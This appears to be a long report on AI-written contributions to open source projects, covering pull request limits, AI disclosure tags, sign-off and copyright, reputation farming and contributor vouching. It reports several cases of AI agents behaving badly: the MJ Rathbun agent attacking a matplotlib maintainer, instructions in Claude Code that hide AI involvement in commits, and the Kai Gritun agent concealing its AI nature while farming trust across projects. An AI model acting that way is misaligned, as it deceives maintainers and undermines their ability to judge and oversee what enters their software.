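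A cap is better suited to regular contributors who send many pull requests. In the projects that Afroz and colleagues studied, nearly all of the extra pull requests came from people who had contributed before. But the cap won't apply to some of them, because they have write access or an exemption. It also doesn't stop someone from sending one pull request to each of several hundred projects. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is looking at controls that work across projects.

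There is a little evidence about the effects of written policies. *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (2026), by Yunqi Chen, Thomas Zimmermann and Bianca Trinkenreich, examines 385 of them. According to a summary by Hora and colleagues, after adopting a policy, projects saw more disclosure of AI use, more engagement from maintainers and fuller discussion during review. Fuller discussion can also take more of a maintainer's time. Hora and colleagues consider it an open question whether the countermeasures reduce low-quality contributions without discouraging good ones.

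### Hidden AI use, unread rules and good fixes

A ban on AI-written code is hard to enforce because a careful person can use AI, tidy up the result and say nothing. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* recounts an argument about this in a discussion of the rules for GCC, a widely used compiler. One commenter, quotemstr, argued, "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Another, dskoll, replied that people who lie about a contribution have to keep answering questions about code they didn't write, and eventually slip up.

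A maintainer of Linux manual pages, who has enforced such a ban, finds it easy to recognise AI in substantial patches from people he doesn't know. AI-written patches tend to get something basic wrong and do the same thing perfectly two lines away. But he knows only about the cases he caught, and this clue will become rarer as models make fewer basic mistakes. Maintainers who act on suspicion, as QEMU's do, will catch more violations but also reject some code that people wrote themselves.

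How much a hidden violation matters depends on the reason for the ban. If maintainers want to save time, a patch that looks like careful human work takes no longer to review than one that is. If they want to keep out code of doubtful origin, a hidden violation is worse than an open one, because they won't know which code to remove if a legal problem arises.

Instruction files have a different weakness: an agent may not read them or may ignore them. The agent MJ Rathbun could have found matplotlib's restriction in the contributing guide, but it promised to get better at reading such policies only after attacking a maintainer. OpenAI's speedrun agent did read the project's instructions, and followed them against its operator's orders. An agent should treat a project's rules as limits on what it may send there, not as permission to send it. Maintainers can't count on that, so a notice like llama.cpp's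 will mostly stop agents that were already inclined to follow rules. GitHub's settings work even on agents that read nothing, because the platform doesn't let them open the pull request.

Sometimes an agent breaks the rules by sending a correct fix. The maintainer can close the pull request and leave the bug in place, or ask for an exception if the project has a procedure for that, as NetBSD does. She can also treat the pull request as a bug report and write the fix herself. That takes longer, and if the ban exists for legal reasons, she can't copy the agent's patch. For a minor bug, she may reasonably decide that none of this is worth her time. A security hole, as at curl, is harder to leave unfixed, so if she refuses the agent's code, she still has to fix the problem.

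### Judging the sender or the code

Many of these filters screen contributors before anyone reviews their changes. Mypy, which checks Python programs for certain errors, closes new contributors' pull requests if they are mostly AI-generated with little human input. Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through large systems, limits how many pull requests a newcomer may have open. Some projects require an existing member to vouch for a newcomer. GitHub plans to automatically exempt contributors from its cap if they have an older account, belong to the organisation or have already had a pull request merged in the project.

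A first-time contributor may have none of these credentials, however good her code is. MJ Rathbun's demand that maintainers judge the code and not the coder is more persuasive when a human beginner makes it, because the beginner faces restrictions prompted by other people who flooded projects with patches. Hora and Robbes warn that measures against slop may hinder legitimate contributors.

How much a new contributor loses depends on how the project filters pull requests. A cap of one or two open pull requests hardly affects someone with a single patch. If she has to discuss a large change before sending it, as Docusaurus requires, she may have to wait, but she may also avoid writing something the project doesn't want. If only collaborators can open pull requests, she can't contribute in the usual way and has no obvious way to earn the trust needed to become one.

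Maintainers reply that a project owes no one a review. The maintainers of rqlite, a small database, warn that they may close submissions that look like slop without comment. Bonzini's proposal for QEMU would let contributors ask to send larger AI-generated changes as experiments, with "no obligation to accept them". The maintainers of FastAPI, a Python toolkit for building web services, compare low-effort AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack on human effort. An open source licence also lets people use a rejected change in their own copy of the program, though they must then maintain that copy themselves.

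This is a good answer to anyone who claims a right to have their code judged on its merits, since such a right would require maintainers to read every submission. A contributor's record is imperfect evidence, but maintainers can check it in seconds.

A project can be worse off for turning strangers away, even when it is entitled to do so. Neil James, who maintained Balter's WordPress plugin for years, was a stranger to the project when he first filed a bug report. He couldn't have filed it if Balter had been able to restrict his issue tracker to collaborators in 2017 and had done so.

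## Disclosing that AI was used

Maintainers can ask contributors whether they used AI instead of guessing. Nearly half of the policies that Hora and colleagues collected require contributors to disclose it. Such a rule takes one line to write, but projects disagree about what contributors should disclose and where, and contributors who disclose their AI use sometimes do worse than those who don't.

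### What there is to disclose

Disclosure means telling the recipient of a contribution that AI was used, and how. It differs from attribution, which records who deserves credit. RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, requires contributors to name the agent and model they used, but tells them not to list the agent as a co-author.

Disclosure differs from detection, in which a reader infers from the code or the account that AI was probably involved. Detection doesn't depend on the sender's honesty, but the reader can be wrong. Disclosure is also separate from sign-off, which is a named person's statement that they approve the contribution and take responsibility for it. A person can sign off on a patch without mentioning that an agent wrote it, and an agent's full disclosure about itself doesn't mean that anyone approved its work.

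Someone who fixes the crash on dates before 1970 with an agent's help could tell the maintainers that she used AI, which tool and model she used, and which parts they produced, such as the tests but not the fix. She could also say whether she read the result and whether she or the agent opened the pull request. Hora and colleagues counted 122 requirements about what to disclose. Of these, 56 asked how the contributor used AI, 40 asked for the agent's name, 16 for the extent of its use and 9 for the model version. Their categories don't include whether a person read the result. Many policies require somebody to review the change, but a contributor can satisfy the disclosure rule without saying whether she reviewed it.

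### Tags, checkboxes and bot accounts

Contributors can disclose AI use in a line at the end of the commit message. An edition of the Linux kernel documentation asked contributors to write "Assisted-by" followed by the agent's name and the model version. Claude Code adds a "Co-Authored-By" line naming the model, unless the user turns it off with a one-line setting that VelvetShark describes. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) goes further and recommends recording the agent as the commit's author, so that "Claude Code" appears in the project's history where a person's name normally would.

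Other projects use checkboxes. Mozilla.ai's *AI Generated Code Isn't Cheating* (2026) describes the template for its any-llm project, where contributors tick whether they used no AI, used it for drafting or refactoring, or used it to generate all of the work. They also name the model and tool, and tick a box if they understand the code. A labelled bot account, such as Devin's, shows that the submitter is an AI agent before a reviewer opens the pull request.

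| Form | Example | What a reviewer learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Assisted-by" line | "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus" | AI helped, and which model | Which parts it wrote, and whether anyone read them |
| "Co-authored-by" line | "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5" | The same, with credit to the model | The same |
| Agent as commit author | "Claude Code" in the author field | An agent made the commit | Who ran it, and whether anyone read the change |
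| Checkbox | "This is fully AI-generated" | Roughly how much the AI did | Whether the sender ticked the right box |
| Labelled bot account | A "bot" mark beside the name | Software sent it | Who runs it, and whether it uses AI at all |

Contributors can make the tags more informative by listing what the model did. Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, instructed his agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which lists the tasks but doesn't name the model.

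Where the disclosure goes also affects who can use it later. Of the 105 disclosure locations that Hora and colleagues found in policies, 68 were pull request descriptions and 28 were commit messages. A description is enough for a reviewer, but a commit message stays with the code when somebody copies the project, so it is more useful to a maintainer who has to find and remove AI-written code years later. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, asks for disclosure in both places.

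### How often contributors disclose

Raskin and colleagues looked at pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. Submitters disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of them, and only after a maintainer asked in 1.6%. In the remaining 84.5%, they never disclosed it.

These figures are weak evidence about contributions that nobody flagged. Failing to disclose can break a project's AI policy and get a pull request flagged. People who disclose and check their work are less likely to have it called slop, so the sample probably contains too few of them. It also misses people who hid their AI use successfully. The disclosure rate among all AI users could therefore be higher or lower than 14%. Some of the flagged senders may not have used AI and so had nothing to disclose.

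*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) avoids this selection by searching every pull request in 19 projects for disclosures. Eight are mainstream scientific Python projects whose templates all ask about AI. In the median project of this group, 4.56% of 2026 pull requests had a disclosure. The other 11 are quantum computing projects, only three of which ask about AI, and their median was 0.43%.

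Those percentages include pull requests made without AI, so they aren't compliance rates. If half of the pull requests in the median mainstream project involved AI, about one in eleven of those disclosed it. Nobody knows the real share, but everyone complied only if it was under 5%. A project's overall rate can also mostly reflect one person. In one project, half of the 2026 commits carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

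Whether a commit credits AI seems to depend heavily on the tool's default settings. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) collected 14,300 commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms. Of these, 29.5% explicitly credited AI with helping, but the rate was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot. The credit line that Claude Code adds automatically is a simpler explanation for much of this gap than greater openness among Claude's users, though they may be more open too. The share of explicit credits rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025. The search could find only commits that mentioned AI somewhere, so it can't show how many people used AI without mentioning it.

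### Whether a label changes the review

Reviewers' opinions of real pull requests can't show whether disclosing AI use makes them judge the sender more harshly, because the AI-written pull requests may be worse. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey that asked the same reviewers about human and AI pull requests, avoids causal claims for this reason. A fair test would show reviewers identical code with different labels about AI use.

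Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, ran such a test with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs, from four fictional colleagues, two junior and two senior. In each pair, one colleague's commit message ended with a sentence disclosing that AI had helped generate the code, and the other's said that no AI had. The researchers shuffled the code among the colleagues, so every piece appeared with every combination of seniority and AI disclosure.

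The AI label had no measurable effect on reviewers' ratings of the author's competence, their ratings of the code, or the number of comments they left. Competence ratings were 0.034 standard deviations lower with the label, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to +0.061. Reviewers did respond to job title, rating senior authors 0.178 standard deviations more competent for the same code.

Butler and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Gai, Hou and Tu at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent. Nearly all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. Only 41% of that company's engineers had adopted it, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used AI to generate code. Reviewers may stop penalising AI use once they use AI themselves, which could explain why the two studies' results differed,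 although the companies also differed in other ways.

The Microsoft result may not apply to a volunteer reading a patch from a stranger. The engineers believed they were judging colleagues, and the label described a person who had used a tool, not an agent working alone. An older brain-imaging study by Huang and colleagues, also summarised by Butler and colleagues, found that engineers rejected patches more often when they were labelled as machine-produced. Some of the Microsoft participants may also have missed the sentence about AI. Of those who left written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the code was labelled, compared with 7 of 236 when it wasn't, so at least some had noticed.

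The evidence from open source projects themselves is weaker. Kraishan found that commits with explicit credit to AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, but that the tone stayed neutral. The commits may have differed in size or difficulty, so the label may not have caused the extra attention. Even if it did, many maintainers want the label so that they can question the code more closely, which is little trouble for a contributor who understands her code.

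### Honest senders and silent ones

If disclosure does lower the chance of a merge, contributors have a reason to conceal their use of AI. Suppose a project would merge 60% of a contributor's patches if the maintainers thought she had used no AI, 50% if she disclosed it, and none where they caught her concealing it. If they catch one concealed case in ten, concealing it gets 54% of her patches merged. Disclosure would get more merged only if they caught more than one in six. Under a complete ban, a disclosed patch has no chance, so anyone who cares only about getting it merged will conceal the AI use.

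De Icaza's team had built and tested 60 to 80 improvements to Godot, an engine for making video games, and he offered the project one small bug fix as a trial. He described his AI workflow honestly, and the maintainers rejected the fix because it broke Godot's rules. He argues that such rules penalise openness and keep useful fixes in private copies, which AI has made easy to maintain. He accepts that a project of Godot's size has to protect its reviewers, and the maintainers may have been right to apply the rule evenly. But he could have had the same code reviewed if he had not said how he made it.

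A project can penalize contributors for not disclosing that they used AI. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests if the maintainers suspect undisclosed use. The promise removes a reason to hide AI use, but the rejection rule can also hurt contributors who used none. They have nothing to disclose, so if the maintainers might mistakenly suspect them, they might be safer falsely claiming that they used AI.

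Penalties also do little to people who can start again after a ban. At curl, reporters soon stopped admitting to AI use, and bans didn't keep them out. But a regular contributor has a reputation to lose if caught lying. Mandatory disclosure is therefore likely to work better on people maintainers already know than on the strangers who worry them most.

### Labels that tools add or leave out

Disclosure labels can also be wrong by accident. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits by people who had not used Copilot, including some who had turned off its chat functions. TechRadar reports that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119 after complaints. A software project hosted by 3GPP, the organisation that sets mobile phone standards, opened an issue, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to replace one such message. Researchers who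 count co-author lines from that period will have included some commits made without Copilot.

Claude Code's source code, which Anthropic accidentally published in 2026, contains instructions telling the model to write commit messages as a human developer would, without mentioning that it is an AI or adding a co-author line. Reports described this as an "undercover mode" that hid AI involvement in public repositories, but it works only in Anthropic's internal builds. In those builds, it switches on by default unless the tool recognises the repository as internal, and no setting forces it off. In the version other people use, the same functions do nothing.

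According to comments in the code, the mode exists to stop unreleased model names and other internal information from leaking. Anthropic could have protected that information without forbidding any mention of AI, so a project that requires disclosure could reasonably object. It isn't clear from the code how many outside contributions Anthropic's staff made in this mode, or whether they disclosed the AI in some other way.

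### The case for making everyone disclose

Mandatory disclosure makes sense only if reviewers would act differently because of it. In July 2026, Jeff Layton proposed that Linux kernel developers drop their "Assisted-by" rule, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it advertised AI companies' products for free, and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, replied that he needed the signal to decide how to review a patch (Greg KH, 2026). Laurent Pinchart also used it to set priorities, though he needed only a readable note when the patch arrived, not a permanent tag.

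Projects have good reason to ask contributors whether an agent wrote their code. A reviewer who knows that one did can check for mistakes that people rarely make, and Mozilla.ai adds that she can criticise the code frankly without worrying about insulting someone. The contributor can usually answer in seconds, whereas the reviewer might spend an hour guessing.

Requiring contributors to name the model is harder to justify. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Carvalho Chehab (2026), pointed out that some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public. Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", and Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated the change. At least one maintainer had been deleting the tags before applying patches, and Corbet asked whether the shorter form would end that practice. Mozilla.ai can use model names to learn which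 tools work well on its code, but it can collect them without requiring everyone to supply them.

Some projects object that AI use is now too common for disclosure to be informative. Hora and Robbes report that the database project ClickHouse doesn't require disclosure because it regards AI as a normal tool, "similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard". When nearly everyone would answer yes, a yes-or-no disclosure does little to help a maintainer decide what to read first. PicoClaw, an AI assistant project, instead asks whether the code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written, which still distinguishes contributions when everyone has used some AI.

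Disclosure may also lead maintainers to judge the label instead of the code. Butler and colleagues found no sign of this at Microsoft, but de Icaza's experience shows how a strict rule can produce the same result even if no reviewer is biased. If careful people disclose more often than careless ones, a maintainer who closed every labelled pull request would turn away the better AI-assisted work and keep reading the rest. Nobody seems to have compared the quality of disclosed and undisclosed AI contributions, so this remains a guess.

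The last objection is that a project can't verify the answers. Kroah-Hartman replied that he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". A disclosure rule gives maintainers grounds to reject a liar's work without arguing about its quality, and projects that adopted written AI policies saw more disclosure afterwards. Maintainers can use the disclosures they get, but they can rarely prove a lie, and a missing label is almost no evidence that AI wasn't used when most AI users leave it out.

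The strongest case is therefore for asking contributors how they used AI and whether they checked the result, in projects that won't reject them for answering. The kernel developers didn't settle on one rule in that discussion. Brauner (2026) also suggested leaving the decision to the maintainers of each part of the kernel. In August, a development version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still included an instruction for assistants to add the tag when they committed a bug fix. The text on the documentation site in early November didn't include that instruction, although individual maintainers may still ask for the tag.

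### Autocomplete, translation and unattended agents

A programmer who accepts her editor's AI suggestion for the end of a line she was about to type anyway would have to disclose it under Ghostty's rule, which covers all AI use in any form. Kornia classes autocomplete as AI assistance, alongside having AI produce a draft. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from her disclosure, and reviewers who see many like it will learn to ignore them.

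Godot tries to avoid this by defining the "substantial" code its policy covers and presuming that changes under 15 lines are trivial. The threshold comes partly from the idea that such short changes can't be copyrighted. It works less well for judging risk, since a one-line mistake can open a security hole. Godot's definition allows for that by also considering the code's complexity, the part of the engine it affects and the contributor's experience.

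A contributor who writes her own code but has AI translate her explanation into English may produce prose that a maintainer associates with slop. Ticking a box that says only that she used AI would reinforce that mistaken suspicion. A kernel developer whom Brauner quotes suggested adding a short comment to the tag, such as "Assisted-by: LLM # translate commit message", so that the reviewer would know she wrote the code herself. De Icaza, who is Mexican and says his English posts tend to have typos, opens his article about AI contributions with a similar note that he had an AI tool fix the writing.

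That kernel developer's other examples end with a joke, "everything and I have no clue what any in here does", but an honest label for an unattended agent's work would have to be similar. Reviewers have the most to gain from disclosure in this case, because nobody has read the change and there may be no one to ask about it, yet this is where the usual labels are least informative. An "Assisted-by" line looks the same whether a person checked the patch thoroughly or never looked at it. PicoClaw's "fully AI-generated" option assumes that the contributor has reviewed the code, so none of its options would be accurate for an agent working alone.

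An unattended agent also has to make the disclosure itself. McGugan (2026) published *AI_POLICY.md*, a short policy for his own projects that he hopes agents will read. Under the policy, an AI-generated pull request must be labeled as AI-generated, name the agent, and link to an issue or discussion where he has approved the solution. An agent can meet the first two requirements without help, but the third requires somebody to talk to him before the code is submitted. An agent that never opens the file will not comply, and McGugan plans to close its pull request with a link to the policy.

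## Authorship, licensing and the identity behind an account

A two-week-old account might submit a fix for a crash on dates before 1970, with a note that Claude wrote it. The maintainers would then know who wrote the code, but not who sent it or whether the sender has the right to license it. When contributors typed their own patches, one person usually wrote the code, held the copyright and ran the account, so one signature could cover all three. An agent's patch may have no human author or copyright owner, and may come from an account that nobody can trace.

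### What a contributor certifies

That signature is usually a sign-off under the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* traces it to Linux kernel developers, who adopted it after SCO Group claimed in the early 2000s that Linux contained its code without permission. The developers wanted contributors to state that they had the right to submit their patches, and wanted a record of who had submitted what. A contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with her name and email address to each commit. By doing so, she certifies that clause (a), (b) or (c) is true of her contribution, without having to specify which, and agrees to clause (d).

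Clause (a) covers original work. The contributor certifies that she created the contribution "in whole or in part" and has the right to submit it under the licence indicated in the file. If an agent drafted the date fix and she rewrote half of it, she created part of it. If she typed one sentence and the agent wrote all the code, it is doubtful that she created any of it, because she only chose the problem.

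Clause (b) covers work based on earlier code. She certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, the earlier code is under a suitable open source licence that lets her submit it with changes. If she told the agent to adapt a function from another project, she can look up that project's licence and sign honestly. But she has no licence to look up if the agent's code closely follows something the model saw in training, because she doesn't know the source. The words "to the best of my knowledge" excuse an honest mistake, but they are a poor excuse if she never tried to find out.

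Clause (c) lets her pass on an unmodified patch from another person who has already certified it. An agent is not a person and can't certify anything, so she can't use this clause to forward an agent's work. She can use it if a colleague made the patch with an agent and signed it. Clause (d) is easy to accept whoever wrote the code, since she only acknowledges that the contribution and the contributor's details will stay on public record.

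| How the patch came about | Clause that could apply | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An agent drafted it and she rewrote much of it | (a) | Whether the agent's part copies someone's code |
| An agent adapted code from a named project | (b) | Whether the licences are compatible, which she can check |
| A colleague made it with an agent and signed it | (c) | Whether the colleague could honestly sign |
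| An agent wrote all of it from a short prompt | (a), read loosely | Whether giving instructions counts as creating part of it, and whether it copies anything |
| An agent wrote it, signed in her name and sent it unread | None | She has certified nothing |

The loose reading has some support, since the Linux Foundation explains that clauses (a) to (c) essentially state that the contributor has the right to submit the work. On that reading, somebody who had no part in writing an agent's patch can sign for it if she has good reason to believe it doesn't copy anyone's work, which the literal reading doesn't allow.

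Maintainers can't tell from a Signed-off-by line whether anyone thought about what it certifies. Git adds the line automatically when a contributor uses the `--signoff` option, and an agent can use that option too. The bot that many projects run on GitHub checks only that the line is there and has the right format.

### Who owns an agent's code

A contributor doesn't have to own a patch to have the right to submit it. If nobody owns it, nobody can object.

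Under US law, probably nobody owns a patch that an agent wrote alone. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material, or material where a person had too little control over the expression. In the Office's view, prompts alone don't give enough control with the technology generally available at the time. A person can still own code she wrote herself, even if it appears within AI output, and her creative changes to that output. Whether she contributed enough depends on the case. The Office's announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), adds that a larger human work can still have copyright if it includes AI-generated material, so a project doesn't lose protection for its other code by merging an agent's patch.

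US courts have so far upheld the requirement for a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for copyright in a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The US Copyright Office refused, and an appeals court agreed. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court could still take up the question in a later case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). Thaler's picture had no human author, so the case offers little guidance on how much of an agent's code a programmer must rewrite to hold copyright in any of it.

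Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* describes how companies have begun to document what their engineers contribute and to rely more on trade secrets. An open source project can't keep its code secret, but it may not need to. If nobody owns an agent's patch, the project and everyone else can use it freely. The lack of ownership hardly matters under the MIT licence, which already lets people do almost anything with the code. It matters more under a licence such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code. The project enforces that requirement through copyright, so a company could in principle take the unowned parts and ignore the requirement. The company would first have to identify those parts, and few projects keep good enough records to show which they are.

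### Copies of somebody else's code

The right to submit code is in doubt when an agent reproduces code that someone else owns. Many open source licences allow reuse only if each copy keeps the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text. If an agent reproduces a function without these, the project that merges it breaks the licence. The project could have used the function lawfully by including them, unless the original licence is incompatible with its own. In that case, the project has to remove the code or get permission.

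A group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes produced nearly verbatim copies of their code without its copyright notices. Their examples show how copying could happen, but not how often it does. One claim relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing copyright information from a work.

They lost that claim on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026), writing for a Ninth Circuit appeals panel, accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and so could bring the case. But the court held that Copilot had not removed the notices, because it created new works that had never contained them. The judges declined to consider a separate argument about the code used in training, because the programmers had forfeited it. Two claims for breach of contract remain. Mullin (2026), in *Victory!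 Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case.

The ruling shouldn't reassure maintainers much, because the judges decided whether the toolmakers had removed copyright notices, not whether a project may publish a copied function. A contributor can search the web for distinctive lines in her agent's patch but could easily miss a copy with different variable names.

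### Why QEMU banned AI code and Debian did not

QEMU's legal objection to AI code depends on a strict reading of the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Under the policy in QEMU's *docs* patch, contributors have to fully understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit. The patch's covering letter suggested reconsidering the ban in a few years, when the law might be clearer.

In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini proposed an exception for patches with "limited creative content", where the creative part is deciding what to change. For example, a contributor may decide to rename a function and have an agent make the change in 300 files. Any competent programmer would produce almost the same patch, so it contains little that anyone could own or have copied. In a separate patch series, Bonzini proposed that maintainers who approve an exception would not be responsible for the code's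 copyright status beyond what the DCO already required of them.

Other projects accept AI code despite the same legal uncertainty. Debian, which assembles a Linux operating system from thousands of programs, rejected a ban in August 2026 and made disclosure voluntary (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). The Linux kernel developers, who invented the DCO, no longer require contributors to declare AI use. *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, calling a ban "utterly stupid". In November, the website Open Source Says No listed AI rules at 221 large or important projects, and only 24 of them banned AI-generated contributions (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*).

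Many projects that accept AI code make the person who submits it responsible for it. The browser-testing project Selenium tells contributors "You are the author" in its policy, quoted by Hora and Robbes. Selenium uses "author" to mean the person who has to read, understand and defend the change, though the Copyright Office might well not consider that person the author. In *What should an AI policy actually govern?*, Brooks (2026) recommends on behalf of the software company Red Hat that projects focus on human accountability instead of banning particular tools.

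Making the contributor responsible doesn't remove the project's legal risk. The DCO is a one-way statement, not a contract, and the project still has to remove any code that turns out to be copied. These projects already accepted this risk with human contributors, who also copy code and sign off on it. QEMU's maintainers are right that a contributor knows less about an agent's sources than about her own. How much this should worry a project depends on how often agents copy code, which the court case leaves open, and how hard the code would be to remove.

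### A record of merged changes

A maintainer who gets a patch from a stranger can look at the stranger's GitHub profile. Merged changes in other projects used to be reasonable evidence that the person could write acceptable code and had cared enough about some project to learn how it worked and answer its reviewers. An agent can write acceptable code without that commitment to a project.

In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil Alexander (2026) calls merged contributions "a kind of currency" for people looking for work. Someone can now ask Claude to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open the pull requests, without using the projects' software.

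Alexander describes a contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018 and then, within a short time, sent his project three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the corrections, signed off the commits in the user's name and credited itself as co-author. The changes were correct, but Alexander wondered why anyone would choose them out of everything in the project that needed work. He concluded that the pull requests were not really about the project and closed all three without comment.

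He admits that this may have been unreasonable, and he can't know what the contributor wanted. Garbutt (2026), another maintainer, lists several sources of low-quality agent contributions. Some users tell an agent to find projects to contribute to, and some bounty programmes pay for agents' work. But an agent may also open a pull request because a bug in the project is blocking its own task, in which case the sender has a real use for the fix.

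Alexander sees the same pattern in security reports. People who find a vulnerability traditionally get credit in its CVE notice, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. The reports his project has received recently were all obviously AI-generated, and it now sometimes declines to issue a notice for a minor flaw. Preparing a private fix and coordinating its release takes the project considerable effort, even when the reporter earned the credit easily.

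Agents can also help people choose where to build a record. In *How I Used Agentic Engineering to Become a Top 5% Contributor*, dparkmit describes spending about a week opening pull requests that nobody reviewed. He then had Claude survey 18 major projects to find where an unknown outsider's work was most likely to be merged. The survey led him to Dify, a platform for building AI applications, where he had 19 pull requests merged in 25 days. Dify's maintainers presumably wanted those changes, but a stranger who sees the merges on his profile could easily assume he had a long-standing interest in Dify.

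### Kai Gritun's two weeks

An account called Kai Gritun, created on 1 February 2026, quickly built a record of contributions across many projects. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and 22 projects had accepted 23 commits from it, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). The projects included Nx, a widely used build tool, and a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare.

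Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but its GitHub profile didn't mention this. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket, found out because the agent emailed him. It introduced itself as autonomous, cited its merged pull requests as evidence of its ability and offered to work on his projects. It also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw. Apostol adds in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the agent took part in technical discussions to improve its patches.

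Socket called this reputation farming, and warned that an attacker could use the same method to win trust and then slip malicious code into important software. Nobody found anything malicious in Kai Gritun's patches, which had passed human review. Socket acknowledged that the projects had improved. Socket sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

The agent's 23 accepted commits were also spread across 22 projects, so no project accepted more than two. A contributor with one accepted fix normally cannot change a project's files directly or publish a release. Maintainers deciding whether to give a contributor more access should therefore look for sustained work in their own project and give little weight to single merges elsewhere.

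People padded their contribution records before AI agents could do it for them. A June 2024 warning (Openwall, 2024) describes accounts that commented on or approved pull requests other people had closed long ago, to look as if they had contributed. Maintainers could spot this by opening the pull request and seeing that the account had done nothing useful, but they can't expose Kai Gritun that way because it did write the patches.

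A track record may still help contributors get their pull requests merged. According to Greptile's *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, maintainers of the OpenClaw repository merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-time contributors, 10.3% from people with two to five pull requests, and 18.6% from people with more than five. Greptile, which sells AI code review, interprets this as filtering by reputation. But regular contributors may write better patches, or people whose early patches failed may have stopped sending them.

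### Machine accounts and vouching

GitHub's terms of service have long prohibited bots from registering accounts, but they allow machine accounts, which a person sets up for automated work. That person accepts the terms, gives a valid email address and is responsible to GitHub for what the account does. Maintainers still may not know who the person is, as with the operator of the matplotlib agent.

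Account age is easy to check but doesn't reveal much. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes inactive GitLab accounts that suddenly flooded QEMU's tracker with AI-written bug reports. One filed 120 plausible-looking issues within a few minutes. The account that sent Alexander the spelling corrections was also years old. According to Chiang, GitHub introduced its planned exemptions from pull request caps on 28 October, and projects can choose the account age or number of earlier merges they require. Kai Gritun would have failed an age requirement. It might have met a requirement of one earlier merge in the projects that accepted its work, but a requirement of two would have excluded it almost everywhere.

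In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, released Vouch, a system that relies on people's judgement of who should be allowed to contribute. In an announcement quoted in *Vouch for an open source web of trust*, he argued that AI had removed the natural barrier to entry that let open source projects trust people by default. Newcomers to a project that uses Vouch can't contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, by commenting in a GitHub issue or discussion or by typing a command. Contributors can also block someone by denouncing them. Each project keeps its own record of these decisions for now, but Hashimoto hopes that projects with similar values will eventually share them.

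Vouch lets a maintainer judge a contributor once instead of every patch they send. An operator can no longer reach a hundred projects in a fortnight just by opening pull requests, because someone in each project has to vouch for the account first. How well this works depends on what that person checks. If they vouch for anyone with a good GitHub profile, an agent with a farmed record will get in. A conversation is better evidence, though Kai Gritun could hold one too. Sharing decisions between projects would save work, but it would also spread the effects of a careless vouch.

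### Attacks from trusted accounts

Checks on newcomers do little to stop a contributor who earns trust and then betrays it. A developer using the name Jia Tan spent years earning trust in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, and in 2024 added a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get in. By then, the account would have been exempt from any limit on new contributors, and the other maintainer could have sincerely vouched for it.

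Shai-Hulud was a worm, a self-spreading program, that infected packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. It stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. Even a perfect identity check would not have stopped it, because the attacker was using the accounts of real people with honest records.

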